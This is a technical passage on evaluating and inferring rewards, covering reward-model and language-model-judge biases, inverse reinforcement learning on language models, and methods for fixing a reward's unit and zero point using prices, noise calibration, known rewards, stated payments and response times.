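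The average scores had a strong positive correlation with the ratings for all five reward models. But some language models scored far too high, and a few scored above models that people much preferred. One example is Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model that its developers had trained further on preference data. The other overrated models had similar training. When Zhu and colleagues scored a wider collection of 228 language models, small models of this kind appeared in the top 60.

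This resembles the Beam Rider error, although the language models need not have been trained on the reward models that scored them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that common training methods or shared data may be responsible. Style was part of the problem. When one reward model chose between answers from the overrated model and a reference model, emoji appeared 357 times in the answers it chose and 150 times in those it rejected.

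Their repair, like the one in Breakout, uses extra human judgements of the overrated policy. They add a constant to the scores of that model's answers until its predicted win rate matches the one implied by people's votes. They then use the corrected scores to relabel pairs of answers, and retrain the reward model on those pairs. Afterwards, emoji were more common in the rejected answers, and the predicted win rates were closer to the human win rates, even for two language models that were not used in the correction.

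Zhu and colleagues measure the remaining disagreement by comparing win rates, a measure that depends on the scale of the scores. They calculate the predicted win rate from score differences using the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1. If one language model's answers always score 0.4 higher than another's, its predicted win rate is 60 per cent. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the predicted win rate to 98 per cent. A large mismatch may therefore reflect a wrong order, a wrong scale or both.

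### Language models as judges

Developers also use one language model to judge the answers of others. Such a judge serves the same purpose as a reward function inferred from behaviour, and researchers can check its rankings in the same way. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) registered their hypotheses in advance and had five judges re-examine 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on nine language models.

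Nine models form 36 pairs. The judges Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered 34 of the pairs as the voters did. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each matched the voters on 30, and GPT-6 Luna on only 21, where guessing would match about 18. Han and Kim had predicted that rankings would be stable across judges, but the results did not support this. They caution that a judge that disagrees with the voters isn't necessarily wrong, since the votes record what users liked.

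Even the best judges agreed with individual votes only a little more often than chance. Unreliable verdicts can still produce a good ranking because random errors average out over many answers, but systematic errors remain. Even with as many as 100 verdicts per pair, Luna failed to reach the voters' conclusion reliably for 16 of 23 pairs.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* has a result that helps explain which systematic errors are harmless. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that with two-level scoring, such as right or wrong, it is enough for the judge to behave in the same way towards every model. Suppose a judge accepts a fraction p of right answers and a fraction q of wrong ones. A model that is right in a fraction V of its answers then has an average mark of

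q + (p − q)V

This has the form kV + d, so the judge's errors change only the unit and zero point of the scale. The ranking stays the same as long as p is greater than q.

With three or more score levels, a judge that treats all models equally may no longer rank them correctly. Suppose answers deserve 0, 1 or 2 points and the judge gives 2 to every answer that deserves 1. A model whose answers all deserve 1 gets an average of 2. It beats a model with 60 per cent of answers worth 2 and the rest worth 0, although the second model's true average is higher, at 1.2 compared with 1.

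Some judges also favour certain models. Han and Kim found that three of their five judges favoured models from their own developer more than the voters did. The bias that Zhu and colleagues found in reward models also raises only some policies' scores.

A second judge is a limited safeguard. Han and Kim looked at the 23 pairs for which the votes showed a clear winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of them and disagreed on the same one, so comparing their conclusions exposed no errors. Requiring either of them to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but left only 8 pairs with a conclusion.

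Rankings can also depend on which comparisons the judge makes. To save effort, some benchmarks compare every language model with a single reference model, called an anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.48 with Chatbot Arena across anchors, which means about 74 per cent of model pairs are in the same order in both rankings. That share is about 77 per cent with QwQ 32B as the anchor and 71 per cent with Athene V2 Chat.

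### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Other researchers treat a language model's answers as demonstrations and try to recover the reward behind its training. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) reports that the recovered rewards align closely with human judgements, but that several rewards can explain the same behaviour. *IR³* (2026) trains a network to pick out the trained model's answer from among a baseline model's answers. It also accepts that more than one reward can explain the behaviour, and doesn't aim to recover the exact reward used in training. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to narrow down the possible rewards by concentrating on examples that the inferred reward gets wrong.

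The most informative experiment for our purposes is in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true reward. They then used Bayesian IRL to infer a distribution over reward functions from pairs of answers, one from the trained model and one from the original. The inferred probabilities were more accurate for comparisons between two answers than for judgements about single answers, as we would expect when the reward's scale and level are unknown.

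Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five batches and updated the distribution after each one. As a final test, they retrained the original model on the mean inferred reward. With the reward inferred after the first batch, the model avoided toxic words by producing repetitive, broken-off text. With the rewards inferred after later batches, toxicity fell about as much as it did under the true reward, and the text stayed fluent.

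Uncertainty about the inferred reward was also higher for text that differed more from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. That could help an evaluator spot the language-model equivalent of the do-nothing policy. However, some of this correlation is automatic. The reward is a weighted sum of features, so uncertainty about the weights has a larger effect on answers with extreme feature values, which are also furthest from the average of the data. In Breakout, a check for high uncertainty would have flagged the best policy as well as the worst kind.

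Each of these comparisons is between a trained model and the model it started from. They don't show whether the inferred reward would correctly rank several models that different developers trained in different ways, which is closer to the evaluator's usual problem.

A reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers also does not fully predict how it will perform in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained language models with 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate reward model that stood in for the true reward. Accuracy measures that accounted for how much an error harms training predicted the improvement better than ordinary ranking accuracy did. Even so, the paper concludes that evaluating reward models reliably remains an open problem and may require more than adjustments to ranking accuracy.

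## Fixing the scale with further information

Suppose running policy B instead of policy A costs the delivery robot's owner an extra 4 euros of electricity per episode. The owner can't decide whether to switch from a ranking alone, because it doesn't show whether B's lead is worth more than 4 euros. With a = c = 1, the inferred values of A, B and C are 6, 7 and 3, but the same behaviour would fit 6k + d, 7k + d and 3k + d. B's lead over A is k, so the owner needs to know k in euros. To decide whether to run the robot at all, the owner would also need to know d.

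### Putting a price on one feature

The easiest way to find k is to use a feature with a known price. If a delivery is worth 5 euros to the owner, and the owner's choices show that c/a = 1, then a collision costs 5 euros too. B makes two fewer deliveries than A but has three fewer collisions, so it is worth 15 − 10 = 5 euros more, and the switch pays for itself. We don't need to know β, because it cancels when we divide one weight by another.

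A price also settles averages that would otherwise depend on the choice of unit. When a collision might cancel either 0.2 or 1.6 deliveries, B led A by an average of 0.7 deliveries. If a delivery is worth 5 euros in both cases, that lead is 3.50 euros, and the switch no longer pays.

Transport economists use the same method to value travel time. Suppose the weights in a model of route choice are −0.1 per minute of travel and −0.5 per euro of toll. A minute is then worth 0.1/0.5 = 0.20 euros, or 12 euros an hour. Tran and colleagues say that such a model can support values of time if it has the right set of alternatives, the right utility function, a normalised scale and a suitable treatment of endogeneity. Endogeneity here means that price is correlated with something the model leaves out. For example, if toll roads are also smoother, drivers will seem to mind tolls less than they do. If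 that halves the estimated weight on tolls, an hour appears to be worth 24 euros.

Analysts can't see which routes a driver considered, so a driver who has never heard of a faster free route will look like someone who doesn't care about time.

We also need a precise estimate of the priced feature's weight, because we divide by it. If the toll weight of −0.5 has a standard error of 0.2, weights within one standard error give values from 9 to 20 euros an hour.

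Finally, the price must equal what the feature is worth to the demonstrator. If an employee with a fixed wage steers the robot, the 5-euro delivery fee goes to the firm, while c/a describes the employee's priorities. Multiplying the fee by c/a then gives an amount in euros that is neither the firm's valuation nor the employee's.

### Measuring the demonstrator's noise

If we know the noise level τ, we know k. The owner preferred nine deliveries to eight 73 per cent of the time, so a delivery is worth τ. Ghosal and colleagues' idea of calibrating β on known rewards also works with money and gives τ in euros. Suppose the owner does a paid task and picks the better of two options 55 per cent of the time when they differ by 1 euro. Then 1/τ = log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, so τ is 5 euros and a delivery is worth 5 euros.

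The options in the paid task should differ by enough money to give a precise estimate of τ. With 600 choices, a frequency of 55 per cent has a standard error of 2 percentage points, and the range within one standard error puts τ between 3.50 and 8.30 euros. If the options differ by 5 euros instead, the owner is expected to pick the better one 73 per cent of the time, and 600 choices narrow the range to 4.60 to 5.50 euros.

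A larger worry is that the owner may be more careful with money than when judging recordings. An error in τ multiplies every difference in value by the same factor:

| True τ when judging recordings | Value of a delivery | B's lead over A | C's regret | Is B worth an extra 4 euros? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 euros | 2.50 euros | 2.50 euros | 10 euros | No |
| 5 euros | 5 euros | 5 euros | 20 euros | Yes |
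| 10 euros | 10 euros | 10 euros | 40 euros | Yes |

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make a more basic objection to using noise as a unit. People will almost always prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. A Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important, although one matters far more. How often people make mistakes may depend on how hard a difference is to see rather than how much it matters. In a recording of the robot, a collision is easy to spot, but nine deliveries look much like eight. If the owner's mistakes came from miscounting, c/a would also be wrong, and knowing the price of a delivery wouldn't correct it.

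### Adding a known reward to the task

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to get a unit for the reward from a demonstrator who never makes mistakes. They assume that a person brings the same private reward θ to every task, that each task adds a reward R that the observer knows, and that the person behaves optimally for θ + R. In their driving example, θ covers courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers, and R might be a reward for parking successfully.

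The observer can estimate the unknown reward θ by varying the known reward R. Suppose the person can stay in a state where θ is between −1 and 1 or leave for a reference state with a reward of zero. With R = 0, the person stays if θ is positive. If they do, the observer next tries R = −0.5, and the person stays only if θ is above 0.5. Each task halves the range, so seven tasks are enough to find θ to within 0.01. One demonstration covers all the states, so a task with more states doesn't need more demonstrations.

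Amin and colleagues prove that two private rewards lead to the same behaviour in all such tasks only if they differ by a constant. Because R stays the same, doubling θ would now change some choices, so θ has the same unit as R.

This only works if the person values R at its stated amount. Someone who treats a promised euro as worth 50 cents will appear to have a private reward twice as large as it really is. The observer must also be able to choose the tasks. If the tasks come from elsewhere, Amin and colleagues can limit the number of serious mistakes a learning program makes, but they can't guarantee that it finds θ.

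*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proves that changing R without changing the environment can be enough, but the available policies must differ in every feature and every combination of features. If all the robot's policies led to the same number of collisions, no bonus would reveal how bad the owner considers a collision.

### Using policies with known values

If we know the values of two policies, and those values differ, we can calculate both k and d. Suppose the owner's accounts show that B earns 42 euros per episode and C earns 22. Their inferred values are 7 and 3, so k = (42 − 22)/(7 − 3) = 5 and d = 42 − 5 × 7 = 7. Policy A, with an inferred value of 6, should then earn 37 euros. This assumes that the accounts include everything the owner cares about.

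We can try the method on the Atari results. In the 2019 Breakout test, the true scores of the weakest and strongest versions of the program were 2.2 and 43.8. Given those two scores, the method predicts 15.5 and 25.5 for the two versions in between. Their actual scores were 16.6 and 26.7, so the predictions were quite good.

The method does less well on the 2020 results for Beam Rider. If we set the scale using the weakest and strongest of the four ordinary policies, we would predict scores of 772 and 1,957 for the two in between, which actually scored 703 and 1,829. We would also predict about 4,900 points for the policy that does nothing, but it scored 0. Two known values can correct the reward's unit and level, but not other errors in it. A third policy, preferably an unusual one, is therefore worth measuring to check the predictions.

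The two known policies should also be far apart. If we had used the two weakest Beam Rider policies, we would have predicted 2,092 for the strongest, which scored 2,587. Measurement error also matters more when the two policies' averages are close. If each average in the owner's accounts has a standard error of 2 euros, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 2.83 euros. That is 14 per cent of the 20-euro gap between B and C, but 57 per cent of the 5-euro gap between A and B.

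Sometimes outcomes are available only for the demonstrator's own policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes how to use a separate sample that records states and outcomes but not actions, such as historical results of standard medical care. The average outcome in each state fixes the average reward there, which removes the ambiguity due to shaping. In a simulation with 20 actions, adding such a sample improved the recovered reward.

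However, the method assumes the noise level is known, and these outcomes can't determine it. In the three-action task with frequencies of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the demonstrator's own policy is worth −0.80τ plus an unknown constant. If its average outcome is 50, the constant could be 50.8 with τ = 1 or 58 with τ = 10. A trial that always uses action 2 is worth −1.61τ plus the same constant. If that trial's average outcome is 42, the difference of 8 equals 0.81τ, so τ is 9.9. We can then predict an outcome of about 35 for action 3, which nobody has tested on its own.

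### Scores relative to random and expert play

People often report game-playing results on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For the robot, the random policy was worth −4, and we can treat B, worth 7, as the expert. A then scores 91 and C scores 64. These scores don't depend on k or d, for the same reason that normalised regret doesn't.

A point on this scale is one percent of the gap between two particular policies in one task. In the owner's building, the gap is 11 deliveries, or 55 euros, so B's lead of 9 points over A is worth 5 euros. In a hospital where the gap between random and expert behaviour is 5,500 euros, the same lead would be worth 500 euros. Averaging scores over the two buildings would treat these leads as equal.

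*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) normalises the rewards of states in a similar way, giving the worst state 0 and the best state 1. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the task also had a state with a reward of −96, the original four would become 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1, although the differences between them would matter just as much to the agent.

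Random and expert play can provide a real unit for the reward if someone measures what each is worth, because they are then two policies with known values.

### Asking people how strong their preferences are

Many features have no market price, but an evaluator can ask people what they would pay for them. Whitfill and Slocum did this for answers from language models. Five people looked at pairs of answers, picked the better one in each, and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Their data set has more than 25,000 judgements.

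Asking the labellers to state an amount as well added little to the cost. They earned about 15 dollars an hour and said the extra question added roughly 6 to 10 per cent to the time for each pair, so if an ordinary comparison takes two minutes and costs 50 cents, the question would add 3 to 5 cents. But on a small test set, the labellers agreed with one another only about 67 per cent of the time.

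Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the amounts helped to choose between two language models. The models differed on only three prompts, so it was practical to ask labellers which one they preferred overall. Over 401 cases, a training method that used the amounts favoured the preferred model 90 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a method that used only which answer had won. This may overstate the benefit, because they piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising. In full-scale training, the two methods favoured the better answer about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 per cent). Weighting each pair by the stated amount gave 56.7 and 52.8 per cent, so the improvement was mainly on pairs that people cared about.

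These experiments don't yield values in dollars. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, which makes the labellers comparable but removes the currency. The labellers also stated some of their judgements relative to a reference improvement worth 1, rather than in money. An evaluator who wants an absolute claim would have to keep the raw amounts, but then a labeller with more money to spend could dominate the average. The labellers never actually paid anything, though Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly. They also assume that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person.

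It is easier to ask only which of two preferences is stronger. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to rank comparisons by strength of preference as well as to predict the winner of each. Under reasonable assumptions, a full ordering by strength determines the reward up to a change of unit and level. That is enough to rank policies that involve chance, but not to tell whether B's lead is worth 4 euros.

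Kaufmann and colleagues tested several indicators of preference strength on a public data set in which four people had judged each pair of answers. Agreement among the four worked best. Using it raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3 percentage points, and matched the final score of the ordinary method with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Measuring agreement takes several people per pair, however, so this may not save labour. Using the annotators' own ratings of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

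### Timing the choice

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the *drift diffusion model*, a standard model in psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a barrier at height h for one option or −h for the other. If the evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the reward gap Δ, then

P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2hΔ))

mean time = h × tanh(hΔ) / Δ

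The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2h, so a more cautious person, with a higher barrier, makes fewer mistakes. Suppose two people each pick the better option in 88 per cent of their choices, which means hΔ = 1. One has h = 1 and Δ = 1 and takes 0.76 seconds on average. The other has h = 2 and Δ = 0.5 and takes 3.05 seconds. We can't distinguish them by their choices, but we can tell from their times that the slower person is more cautious and has the weaker preference.

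Response times are also informative when choices are nearly deterministic. With h = 1, someone who is right 99.9 per cent of the time takes 0.29 seconds on average, and someone who is right 99.99 per cent of the time takes 0.22 seconds. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that, for linear rewards, the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the reward, and that using response times makes it grow far more slowly.

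Even so, response times don't give the reward an outside unit. Both formulas set the noise in the evidence to 1, but multiplying the drift, the barrier and the noise by 100 would leave the choices and response times unchanged. *Semantic influences on object detection* therefore interprets the drift as a ratio of signal to noise. Researchers fix the noise at different values, usually 0.1 or 1, which changes the size of every estimate except the time spent on things other than deciding. *Systematic Parameter Reviews in Cognitive Modeling* had to convert published estimates to a common scale, and excluded 25 articles because the value they used couldn't be determined.

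Sawarni and colleagues also treat the barrier h as known and set it to 1. If h is unknown, they learn the ratio Δ/h, so two people's ratios are comparable only if both people are equally cautious.

The evidence from real response times is mixed. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) analysed an experiment in which people chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. A model fitted to 100 choices from each person predicted 40 more with an average error rate of 6 per cent. Including response times improved the predictions and gave higher discount factors, meaning that people seemed more patient. But response times did poorly in the language-model experiments of Kaufmann and colleagues, possibly because the annotators were also filling in other labels while being timed.

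### Why more behaviour of the same kind doesn't help

Further demonstrations from the same owner in the same building only make the estimate of β times the reward more precise. Demonstrations in other buildings provide more information about the reward but still don't fix its scale. Amin and Singh prove that an optimal agent behaves identically under R and αR + c in every environment, where α is any positive number and c is any constant. They compare rescaling the reward to counting it in cents instead of dollars. An observer who can choose any environments needs only a small number of them to remove all the other ambiguity.

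In their 2017 paper, Amin and colleagues mention that a slightly more complex version of their proof works when every task reward is zero and only the environment changes. By the 2016 theorem, however, that version can recover the private reward only up to scale, because it no longer includes the known nonzero reward that set the unit.

Some papers about softmax demonstrators show that the reward can be determined up to a constant, but only if τ is known. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the two-environment theorem of Cao and colleagues, which takes τ as given, into a condition that is easy to check. With 10 states and 4 actions, two experts give 40 linear equations for 20 unknown state values, and the reward is determined up to a constant if the coefficient matrix has rank 19. The right-hand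 side of each equation is τ times a difference between the experts' log probabilities, so doubling τ doubles the solution. The paper also gives conditions under which a reward built from known features "can be exactly recovered", but this too depends on knowing τ.

They also prove that no number of experts is enough if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything the agent does. An extra reward for sunny days would never affect anyone's choices. It would also add the same amount to the value of every policy in a given environment, so it wouldn't affect comparisons between them.

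Economists often set the reward of a reference action, such as doing nothing, to zero in every state. *Identification and Anchors*, econirl's guide for users of estimation software, proves step by step that this removes the ambiguity that shaping causes. The guide warns that a wrong reference reward fits the observed behaviour just as well as the right one, and it lists the scale of the noise as something to check separately.

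In the three-action task, giving action 3 a reward of zero makes action 1 worth τ log 7 ≈ 1.95τ and action 2 worth τ log 2 ≈ 0.69τ. Setting the value of action 3 to 3 euros instead only adds 3 euros to the value of every action. To find τ, we need the value of a second action. If action 3 is worth nothing and action 1 is worth 10 euros, then τ is about 5.14 euros and action 2 is worth about 3.56 euros.
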